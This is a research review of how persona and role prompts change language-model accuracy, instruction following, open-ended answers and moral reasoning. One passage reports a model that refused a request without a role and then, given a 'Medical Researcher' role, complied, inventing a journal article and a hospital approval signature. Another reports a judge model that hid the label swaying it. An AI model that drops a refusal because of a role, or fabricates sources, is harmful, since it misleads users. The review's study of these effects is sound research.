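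Suppose a model scores 60% when given a persona with a primary education, 64% with a high school education and 63% with a graduate education. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so $\tau = 1/3$. The value ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect ordering.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas met the first standard on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, but often by making no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks with one type of expert. With highly specialised expert personas, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11%.

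Simple labels such as "expert in biology" had no significant effect on average. The significant gains came from personas that another model wrote after reading the question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization" or "expert in properties of the ceiling function". These personas may work as hints; for example, the last one tells the model that the problem involves the ceiling function. Testing this would require giving the model the topic without the expert role.

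Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or colour, sometimes lowered scores surprisingly far. The worst name or colour significantly changed scores on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and some drops were close to 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the effect, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be low even when none of the names or colours matters. But a regression that compared the personas across all models and tasks also found significant losses from irrelevant details. Larger models were no more robust to these details than small ones.

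On 3% to 14% of tasks, every irrelevant persona in the group beat the no-persona baseline. If an irrelevant persona such as "Your name is Kai" can raise a score, a higher score with "You are an expert in mathematics" doesn't show that the expertise caused the increase.

Relevant attributes had small average effects. Each additional level of education added 0.7 percentage points, and each additional level of specialisation added 0.8. Each step towards a matching field, from unrelated to related to exact, added 0.2, so an exact match added 0.4 points over an unrelated field. Zheng and colleagues found the same advantage for roles in their own field. Although they used different benchmarks and mostly different prompts, both studies found that matching the expert to the subject has an effect too small for any user to notice.

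Expert personas helped or did no harm on history questions in all nine models, but on physics and engineering questions they did harm or failed to help.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by telling the model to ignore irrelevant details, by having it answer without a persona and then revise, and by combining the two methods. These remedies made the two largest models more robust and kept expert personas from lowering their accuracy, but they made the smaller models perform worse.

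### Better format, worse facts

An expert role might still help with tasks judged on more than correctness. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that roles help when a model depends on what it learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests. They expect roles to hurt when the model depends on facts from pretraining. They tested six open models, five of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

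On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. For open tasks they used MT-Bench, on which an LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 10. The paper's table gives these results for Qwen2.5-7B with an expert matched to each category:

| Category | No persona | Matching expert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 7.95 | 8.55 | +0.60 |
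| Reasoning | 7.30 | 7.70 | +0.40 |
| Extracting information | 6.15 | 6.35 | +0.20 |
| Writing | 7.20 | 7.30 | +0.10 |
| Role-play | 7.55 | 7.65 | +0.10 |
| Maths | 8.50 | 8.35 | −0.15 |
| Coding | 7.40 | 6.75 | −0.65 |
| Humanities | 8.40 | 7.55 | −0.85 |

The paper's text gives different figures from its table for some categories, including +0.65 for extraction and −0.20 for humanities. In the table, only the changes for STEM and humanities clearly exceed the margins of error. The STEM gain may come from formatting, since Hu and colleagues say that the persona added no facts but produced a structured format closer to what the judge expected.

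Their general rule doesn't fit every model. With the matching expert persona, Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, and its average score fell from 8.74 to 7.16. In the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, almost any persona raised scores on reasoning, coding and STEM, and an expert was no better than a random one. The researchers attribute this to the longer prompt.

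The clearest gain was in safety, where a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. That persona is close to a direct instruction to refuse, so the gain is weak evidence that expertise helps.

Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system that tries to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. It trains a model on its own output in five stages:

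1. The model writes questions that would suit each of twelve personas.
2. It answers each question with and without the persona.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders. The persona's answer counts as better only if it wins both times.
4. A small classifier, called the gate, learns to predict from a question whether the persona's answer would win.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona prompt.

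When a new question $x$ arrives, the gate takes the model's activations $h(x)$ after its first layer and computes

$$R(x) = \sigma(W \cdot h(x)),$$

where $W$ is a set of learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $R(x)$ is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise the original model answers.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73–78% of the safety tests. The model's overall benchmark score rose from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 for matching expert prompts. PRISM also raised the overall scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. With the two reasoning models, the gate almost always left the adapter off.

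PRISM doesn't make the models more knowledgeable, however. None of the five models it was applied to beat its own baseline on MMLU. PRISM protects factual accuracy mostly by not using the persona. The gate learns from the model's own preferences between answers, so if a model preferred a confident wrong answer, the gate would learn to favor it too.

### Why the results disagree

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study to report gains and one of the largest. It tested 20 models with prompts that assigned an expert role, such as mathematician, physicist or literacy specialist, and told the model to think step by step. On seven benchmarks, the role prompt beat both the plain question and the question with "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of comparisons. The largest gain was 44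 percentage points.

| Study | Models | Test | Effect of expert roles on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna | 12 reasoning sets | Higher on 10 sets |
| Zheng and colleagues | 9 open models | 2,410 factual questions | No role significantly better |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 9 open models | 27 tasks | Often no significant change, with some gains and losses |
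| Basil and colleagues | 6 models | About 500 hard questions | No consistent gain |
| Hu and colleagues | 6 open models | MMLU | Lower |
| Khan and colleagues | 20 models, up to GPT-4.1 | 7 benchmarks | Best role often higher |

The studies disagree partly because they report results differently. Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, was tested with eight roles in three positions, which gave it 24 chances to beat each baseline. On a test of 254 questions, the best of 24 equally good prompts would score about five points above their average by chance if their errors were independent. The prompts share the same questions, so the actual effect of picking the best one is smaller. This effect could explain many of the small gains in the study, which has no significance tests, but probably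 not GPT-4o-mini's nine-point rise on AQuA. Zheng and colleagues, who report every role, found no comparable gain on factual questions.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a role prompt appears to help or hurt accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that require common sense, Gemma3-12B scored 85.4% on the plain question and 32.8% with the step-by-step phrase. The role prompt, which also asked for steps, scored 51.4%, which is 34 points below the plain question but 19 above the step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step prompt is the fairer baseline because both prompts ask for steps, but a user would do best with the plain question.

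A prompt without a persona isn't always neutral. The baseline in Basil and colleagues' study, for example, included the phrase "very intelligent assistant". *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) used two baselines, an empty one and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Across seven models and five datasets, 162 personas caused more variation than the paraphrases did. So personas have a larger effect than rewording does, though often not an improvement.

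Some of the largest effects probably reflect the form of the answers more than their correctness. The 44-point gain was Gemma3-12B's rise on AQuA from 23.2% to 67.3%. AQuA questions have five options, so the baseline was close to guessing, yet the same model solved 86% of another set of maths problems without a role. Khan and colleagues scored answers with a program that looked for the first suitable letter or number, and it may have misread the baseline's answers. Large losses may have the same cause. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, expert prompts lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so lost knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

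The wording of the role also affects accuracy, but inconsistently. A longer description helped GPT-3.5 with algebra but made the losses on MMLU worse. GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% on AQuA with the best role from the researchers' list and 68.5% with a role it had chosen for itself. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on AQuA as a politician than in its best expert role.

Models also differ in how strongly they respond to a role. Hu and colleagues found that models with more training in following system prompts gained more on safety and lost more on MMLU. Meincke thinks personas matter less now than when language models first came out, which fits the large gains with GPT-3.5. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the October 2026 paper by Khan and colleagues left out models trained to reason before answering.

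### Removing the economist

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on findings from economics and finance papers. They include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest models tested in this way on an academic discipline. A typical question describes a setting and a change, such as a rise in the minimum wage during a regional recession. The model has to predict whether the paper reported a positive, negative, mixed or non-significant effect on employment. Harder versions also include a related study's result, which may be false.

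The standard prompt begins "You are an expert economist." A shorter variant removes that line, and the overall pattern of results stayed the same, with the false results still causing more errors than the true ones. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the economist role, because the short prompt also drops the definitions of the four possible answers and much of the instruction. "None" is defined as the study finding no statistically significant effect, and a model without that definition might reasonably call a small positive effect positive. The role could improve accuracy while the missing definitions reduce it, or the reverse.

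A third variant, which Lee and colleagues call EXPERT, doesn't isolate the role either. It keeps the same economist role and adds an instruction to treat the related study only as background, so it tests a method. Measuring the effect of the role would require deleting the first line and leaving everything else unchanged.

Describing the setting's time, place and institutions did help, raising average accuracy from 68.0% to 73.6% on one set of questions. That gain is larger than most of the studies above found for an expert role. The description also gives the model information that a real economist would ask for.

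Sounding more like an economist may not improve accuracy on this benchmark. Lee and colleagues had three economists answer ten questions for each task. On the basic economics questions, the economists got 35.6% right, while the closed models averaged 55.8% on the same questions. When a related study pointed to the wrong answer, the economists got 47.2% right and the models 36.3%. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that a model that imitated these economists perfectly would get worse at predicting published results and better at recognising when a precedent doesn't apply.

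## What a role changes in open-ended work

People often assign a role for requests that have no single right answer. A clinical guideline or a critique of a business plan can be free of errors and still leave out points a specialist would have mentioned. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested roles on such requests in eight models. With a role, most of the models gave more detailed and more complete answers, but all eight became worse at following explicit instructions.

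### The same request with and without a role

Ji and colleagues took their requests from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. They prepared the test in five steps:

1. They found conversations in which the user had assigned a role and then asked for a substantial piece of work.
2. They separated the role from the task.
3. They wrote two versions of the request that differed only in the role, and dropped any request that depended on the role or still hinted at it.
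4. They added the same one to three constraints to both versions, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase.
5. They had another model, Qwen3.5-397B, play the user and continue each version for up to five turns.

Each of the eight models produced about 2,680 conversations, half of them with the role.

The first replies give the cleanest comparison because the two requests differ by only a few words. The conversations then diverge because the simulated user responds to what the model wrote. Ji and colleagues also used the same input format for the simulated user in both versions, and it includes the role, so the simulated user could bring the role into a conversation that was supposed to lack one. That would probably make the measured effect too small.

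The sample isn't typical of all requests, because these users chose to assign a role, presumably expecting it to help. ShareGPT also leans towards explanation, information retrieval and coding. *Trust No Bot* (2024) attributes this to people choosing which conversations to share.

A program checks the constraints, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. For everything else, an LLM judge, again Qwen3.5-397B, works through a checklist. A model reads the request without the role and writes three to seven yes-or-no questions for each quality that matters to the task. The judge then applies the same questions to both answers. If an answer passes a share $r$ of the questions, its score is

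$$s = 1 + 4r,$$

so a gain of one point means that the answer passed another quarter of the checklist. These are the main scores:

| Score | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Expert depth | The answer goes beyond a generic explanation, for example by setting priorities, weighing trade-offs or covering unusual cases |
| Procedural completeness | A plan, program or document has every part the user needs |
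| Domain correctness | Facts, rules and calculations look right to the judge |
| Non-fabrication | The answer gives no statistics, citations or names without support in the conversation |
| Consistency | Later replies keep to earlier facts, decisions and formats |

The judge doesn't look anything up, so a true statistic can lower the non-fabrication score if the answer gives no support for it, and the judge can mark a false claim as correct.

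### Results for the eight models

The next table shows the average score with the role minus the average score without it. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Expert depth | Completeness | Correctness | Non-fabrication | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | +0.31 | −0.12 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | +0.33 | −0.08 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | +0.40 | 0.00 | −27.1 |
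| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | +0.45 | −0.03 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.23 | +0.05 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.05 | −17.0 |

The Qwen models gained almost a full point in depth, and the largest gained about as much as the smallest. GPT-5.4 gained less than half as much. Llama's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, and its answers became less complete.

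The models' different starting scores don't explain these differences. Without a role, Claude and the largest Qwen model had nearly the same depth score, 3.26 and 3.24, but only Qwen improved with one. Llama started lowest, at 1.99, and barely changed. Qwen models may respond more strongly to a role.

The gain may not come from expertise. *WildChat* (2024), the paper on that collection, notes that users often make vague requests. Adding "As a cardiologist" makes it clear that the user wants a specialist's answer. "Write this for a specialist" might work just as well, but Ji and colleagues didn't test it.

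Some of the gain also comes from the model agreeing to do a task it would otherwise refuse. In one case, a user asked for a long medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. The model refused when it had no role. With the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, and its scores for depth and completeness rose from 1 to 5. It also made up a journal article and an approval signature from a hospital department head, and its non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6.

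Invented details of this kind weren't common. Ji and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model failed on non-fabrication in 321 of its answers with a role (7.3%). About a third of these failures were unsupported statistics, and a quarter were named people or institutions. Such details tend to stay in a conversation once they appear. When the judge read each reply together with all the earlier ones, the four Qwen models' scores fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second turns and didn't return to their original level.

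### Why instructions get lost

The fall in instruction following is the largest and most consistent result, and it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. One user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and told the model to use no commas. Without a role, the model replied with the pattern alone and passed. As an "analyst", it also introduced the pattern, explained it and noted that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, but it failed because the explanation contained four commas.

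Ji and colleagues think that a role encourages explanation and specific detail, which compete with the constraints. As evidence, they report that losses were largest on constraints that apply throughout the text, such as length limits and forbidden words, and smaller on titles and section labels. But adjusting for length barely shrank the effect, which suggests that extra explanation was not the main cause. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of meeting a constraint with and without the role, went from 0.124 to 0.127, where 1 would mean no effect.

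The scores with a role are also suspiciously alike. Without a role, the eight models met all the constraints 75% to 89% of the time. With a role, all eight fell to between 52% and 60%. A real effect could explain the similarity, but so could a fault in the rewritten prompts, such as a constraint that the role made harder to read.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) independently found an effect in the same direction. It tested seven models with personas on IFBench, another set of constraints that a program can check. The models were less accurate with a persona in most rounds of conversation. However, the personas were fictional characters such as HAL 9000, and a model playing a computer that kills its crew may be more likely to ignore instructions than one playing a cardiologist.

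### Length, other judges and human raters

Answers with a role are usually longer, so Ji and colleagues controlled for length in two ways in the Qwen models, whose answers grew the most. One was to keep only pairs in which the longer and shorter answers were of similar length. The other was a regression. Let $d_i$ be the difference in score for pair $i$, and let $L_i^{\text{role}}$ and $L_i^{\text{none}}$ be the lengths of the two answers. Then

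$$d_i = \alpha + \beta \log \frac{L_i^{\text{role}}}{L_i^{\text{none}}} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever length leaves unexplained. The logarithm is zero when the answers are equally long, so $\alpha$ estimates the role's effect at equal length.

Controlling for length reduced the gain in depth from 0.97 to 0.46 in the matched pairs and to 0.36 in the regression. It reduced the gain in completeness from 0.69 to about 0.2 by either method. Both gains remained statistically significant, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement, though it explains more than half. The loss in non-fabrication disappeared. A role seems to add unsupported details by making answers longer, and a user who reads the longer answer still gets those details.

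In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by telling models to answer in about the same number of words with and without the instruction "Please be expert in your response". For Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, an LLM judge found the "expert" answer more expert in 69% of 500 pairs, but the ordinary answer more efficient in 66%. On a second set of messages, the figures were only 60% and 55%. The expert answers added causes, alternatives, risks and unusual cases, which made the main answer harder to find.

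The additions were much rarer when the task was to answer from a given passage or to edit text. That may help explain why roles improve benchmark accuracy so little, since a multiple-choice question leaves no room to discuss alternatives and risks.

Another worry is that Qwen3.5-397B played the user, judged the answers and was one of the models under test. Ji and colleagues therefore had four models score the same 200 pairs of its answers:

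| Judge | Expert depth | Completeness | Correctness | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | +0.60 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The gain in completeness holds up well across the four judges. The gain in depth nearly disappears when Claude is the judge, and the apparent gain in correctness becomes a loss with two of the four judges. Consistency shows a gain of about 0.1 with Qwen or Gemini as judge, but a loss of about 0.4 with GPT-5.4 or Claude. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, since the depth gain with Qwen as judge was 0.35 on these pairs and 0.96 on the full set.

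Differences in how the judge models treat length may be part of the reason. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with extra text, Gemini and Llama judges tended to choose the longer version and Claude the shorter one. However, those judges chose between two answers, while the judges in the table used a checklist.

Judges may also favour an answer that appears to come from an expert. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling an answer as an expert's shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 percentage points, and the model didn't mention the label in its written explanations. Ji and colleagues hid which answers had a role, but the wording of an answer can still reveal its role. For example, the reply about German salaries began "As an analyst, I will provide".

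Three human raters also scored 100 pairs with the same checklists. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.60 and 0.70, and their agreement with one another was 0.62. The judge therefore applies the checklists much as people do, especially for depth and completeness. But a model wrote the checklists, and the raters didn't test whether answers that pass them are more useful to someone who knows the field.

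### "As a data scientist"

The best example of a possible change in reasoning is a request about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A user asked for a framework, with Python code, to detect, predict and prevent it in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The two versions of the request differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist".

Without the phrase, the model proposed a standard analysis. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, would estimate each patient's risk. A simulation would then estimate how many deaths earlier antibiotics might prevent.

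With the phrase, the model first pointed out an imbalance in the data and proposed SMOTE, which generates artificial examples of septic patients to even up the two groups. It then proposed SHAP, a method for showing clinicians why the prediction model had flagged a particular patient. Finally, it gave different treatment rules for the two injuries: give fluids cautiously for brain injuries, perhaps after drugs that raise blood pressure, and aggressively for spinal injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2, meaning the answer went from passing none of the checklist to passing 80% of it.

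The two answers still differ when rewritten in plain language, so the role changed more than the wording. The second answer points out a problem with the data that the first omits, and it adds a step for explaining predictions, both of which a data scientist would plausibly think of.

The treatment rules are harder to attribute to the role, since data scientists don't usually decide how much fluid a patient gets. They look more like a result of the answer being longer and more detailed, and another role might have produced them too.

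The new methods are probably not all improvements, either. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested corrections of this kind with logistic regression, a common method for estimating risk. The corrections didn't make the models better at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and they made the models strongly overestimate risk. The sepsis model might have used another method, but a hospital would have good reason to check. The explanation step has better support. *Explainable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis in traumatic brain injury* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) developed an explainable model for the same kind of patient.

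The advice on spinal injuries is the most worrying. The answer justified aggressive fluids by saying that neurogenic shock, a collapse in blood pressure after nerve damage, often resembles sepsis. But *Autonomic Dysfunction and Management after Spinal Cord Injury* recommends giving fluids judiciously, with drugs to support blood pressure, to avoid fluid overload. According to the *Chinese expert consensus on the treatment of modern combat-related spinal injuries*, fluids alone don't maintain blood pressure in neurogenic shock, and patients normally need those drugs. Suspected neurogenic shock is therefore a reason to be careful with fluids, not to give them aggressively. An answer can gain 3.2 points for expert depth and still include advice that an expert would question.

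A single example, which Ji and colleagues chose to illustrate their point, can show that a change in content is possible, but not how often the role causes it. The model might sometimes mention imbalanced data without the role. Repeated runs at equal length would show how often it does so with and without the role, and a third version with an unrelated role, such as "as a nurse", would show whether the effect depends on the role being in data science.

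### The voice comes more easily than the perspective

Ji and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 100, how well answers given in a role matched that role's register and perspective. Register covers tone and terminology. Perspective, which they call persona embodiment, covers the role's experience, priorities and value judgments. All eight models scored higher on register than on perspective. GPT-5.4 scored 91 for register and 68 for perspective, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92 and 70, and Llama scored 76 and 47.

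The lower scores for perspective than for register fit the suspicion that a role mostly changes style, but the comparison is weak. Ji and colleagues warn that raters agreed poorly about register, where the judge's scores correlated with each person's at only 0.37 to 0.48. The correlations for perspective were 0.87 to 0.91, so those scores are fairly reliable. The two scores also come from different checklists, and the perspective questions may be harder to pass.

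Both scores also lacked a baseline, because an answer written without a role can't be scored on how well it fits one. A model could already sound like an analyst by default, so the scores don't measure how much of the voice or perspective the role added.

### Letting software choose the role

A user who wants an expert role has to guess which one suits the question. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested whether software could choose it. They wrote prompts for 38 roles, including cardiologist, corporate lawyer, economist and physicist, and 1,140 questions to go with them. GPT-4o mini answered every question in four ways:

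- with no role;
- with a short generic instruction, such as "You are an expert economist";
- with the nearest role, which the software found by turning the question and the role prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picking the closest match;
- with a selected role, where the software made a shortlist in the same way and Gemini Flash chose from it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing how GPT-4o mini had produced it:

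| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Nearest role | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Up-to-date facts | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

The averages barely differ, because gains in depth and safety offset the loss of clarity. With the selected role, clarity fell by 0.35 and depth rose by 0.29. Letting Gemini choose from the shortlist worked better than taking the nearest match, but it didn't restore the lost clarity. A system like PRISM, which controls when to use a persona, would still have to determine whether depth or clarity matters more to the user.

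Xiao and colleagues designed the prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so some of the lost clarity comes from the model following instructions. Answers with a nearest or selected role were also substantially longer, and the scores aren't adjusted for length.

Roles did relatively better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs. Answers with the selected role averaged 4.40 on these, against 4.38 with no role. On conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, answers without a role were clearly better, averaging 4.44 against 4.32. They also had the best averages in finance, law, science and technology. This is some of the most direct evidence on academic subjects, and it gives little reason to assign the role of economist or physicist when the user wants an explanation. A lens prompt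 might do better, since it doesn't have to ask for a specialist's manner, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test one.

Roles had their best results in medicine and psychology, where caution counts in an answer's favour. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested medical roles on five clinical models, with prompts that added only "You are a" and the role. Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper mostly preferred the medical roles' answers for safety. When they compared the quality of the reasoning, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments. If doctors find it this hard to judge medical reasoning from the text, there is reason for some caution about a model's score for expert depth too.

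Abdullahi and colleagues also tested decisions with known answers, in which the model had to send each patient home, to routine care or to emergency care. The roles of emergency physician and emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and often lowered it, by roughly 10 points, on primary care cases. They also made models choose emergency care more often, by 21 points in one model. A model that sent more people to emergency care would show the same pattern even if it were no better at telling who needed it.

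## Whether a viewpoint changes the conclusion, and whose viewpoint it is

Whether a city should charge drivers depends on values as well as facts, so there is no answer key for checking whether an economics lens improved the answer. Experimenters can still measure how often a lens changes the conclusion and whether the stated reasons change with it. Naming a moral theory in the prompt often changes both the conclusion and the reasons. There is much less evidence that a model told to speak for a group of people gives that group's views.

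### One dilemma under two theories

Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, while act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. As Xu and Sun (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, both theories can forbid deceiving a friend. The Kantian objects that deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian objects that it would reduce overall welfare.

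Suppose a friend has written a bad novel and asks whether it's good enough to give up her job for. The truth would hurt her, at a cost of 5 units of welfare. A lie would avoid that, but with probability $p$ it would lead her to resign, at a cost of 40 units. The expected cost of lying is $40p$, so a utilitarian should lie only if

$$40p < 5, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

If she is as likely as not to resign, the utilitarian and the Kantian both recommend honesty. If her contract ties her to the job for five years, $p$ is close to zero and the utilitarian recommends the lie. The Kantian might decline to answer her but still wouldn't lie. A real utilitarian would also consider other harms, such as the damage if she found out, but the verdict would still depend on the consequences.

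An experimenter can check whether a model applies a theory or only borrows its vocabulary by changing a fact that matters to one theory but not the other, such as the contract in this example, and seeing whether the verdict changes under the theory for which that fact matters. A model that only borrows vocabulary might write "From a utilitarian perspective, you have a duty to be honest" both before and after the change.

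### How often a moral theory changes the verdict

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, ran an early test on three sets of moral questions, each built around one theory. They had GPT-4 write a short analysis under a named theory and then give its verdict. The table shows how often it agreed with the answer key on 200 questions from each set:

| Theory in the prompt | Justice questions | Deontology questions | Utilitarianism questions |
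|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Justice | 81.5% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Deontology | 77.0% | 88.5% | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 75.0% | 71.5% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 did best on each set when the prompt used the matching theory. The baseline prompt, which named no theory, also left out the written analysis, so it is fairer to compare the theories with each other. On the deontology questions, the justice prompt beat the baseline by 18 points, and the deontology prompt scored 11.5 points higher still.

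These prompts were partly method prompts. The utilitarian one was about how pleasant the result was for the person in the scenario, and the questions in that set were about which of two scenarios was more pleasant. The prompt was therefore a strong hint, but it differed from utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare. In one pair, the narrator wins or loses at cribbage against an elder brother. Winning is more pleasant according to the answer key, but a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one brother's pleasure to the other's. In up to 39% of its disagreements with the key on this set, GPT-4 replied that neither scenario was more pleasant. At least some of its "errors" may therefore have come from applying utilitarianism.

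A model's verdicts can also change a lot because it applies a theory badly. With the justice prompt, a small Llama 2 model flagged 92% of the cases that the answer key marked as wrong, up from 6%. But its accuracy fell from 53% to 50%, because it also began condemning most of the acceptable cases.

On everyday questions, GPT-4 mostly reaches the same verdict under deontology as under utilitarianism. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on ordinary situations, such as taking out a phone at a cash register. On the easier set, it agreed with human annotators 92.7% of the time under deontology and 95.2% under utilitarianism. Each question had only two possible answers, so the two theories led to different verdicts on at most about 12% of the questions in that set.

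Trolley problems are more likely to separate the theories. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it towards one. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 variations, some of them absurd. The system prompt called the model an ethics expert, either with no further guidance or "guided by" one of nine viewpoints. The model had to answer yes or no and explain its answer:

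| Viewpoint | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Each model answered each combination once, which gives 378 answers per viewpoint. The rise of 16 points under utilitarianism is about five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The fall of 3 points under deontology is less than one. (This treats the answers as independent, which is only roughly true, since they share models and dilemmas.)

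The average fell only slightly under deontology, but answers to some individual dilemmas changed more. When pulling the lever meant sacrificing oneself, all answers were yes with no assigned viewpoint or with utilitarianism, compared with 69% with deontology.

Naming a theory doesn't always settle the verdict either. In a choice between a cat and five lobsters, 29% of the utilitarian answers saved the lobsters, compared with 81% of the fairness answers. A utilitarian can defend either choice, depending on how much a lobster's welfare counts relative to a cat's. The results for single dilemmas need some caution, because the paper's text and appendix give incompatible figures for one about a bribe.

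This experiment was stronger for using the same format in every condition. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of the changes it tested, changing how a prompt asked for a verdict flipped the most verdicts. If the baseline allows free discussion and the lens prompt requires a yes or no, the format alone could explain the difference. Requiring a yes or no may also overstate a lens's effect in ordinary conversation, where a model can say that both choices are defensible.

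### Applying a theory or borrowing its vocabulary

Xu and Sun directly measured whether the reasons changed. They gave moral dilemmas to three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) under Kantian and utilitarian prompts. An LLM judge scored every answer on both theories, regardless of which one the prompt named. For each theory, an answer could earn up to two points on each of three criteria: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. Just naming a theory earned no credit for application, nor did a good argument about a different situation.

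Let $Y_F^{G}$ be the average score for theory $F$, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt named theory $G$. With $K$ for Kantian and $U$ for utilitarian, the separation between the prompts is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(Y_K^{K} - Y_K^{U}) + (Y_U^{U} - Y_U^{K})\right].$$

The score is 0 if the prompts make no difference and 1 if they separate the theories completely. The three models scored 0.74, 0.93 and 0.98 when the prompt only named the theory, and 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 when it also defined it. The name alone worked about as well as the name with a definition, which suggests that models can infer a theory's method from its name. However, both theories are commonly taught in introductory ethics courses, and a less familiar theory might need the definition.

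These scores come from only eight dilemmas. A second LLM judge also found that the prompts separated the theories, although the judges agreed only weakly on how Kantian each answer was. The scores cover the reasons, not the verdicts, so they can't show whether the theory led to the verdict or the model chose reasons to fit the verdict afterwards.

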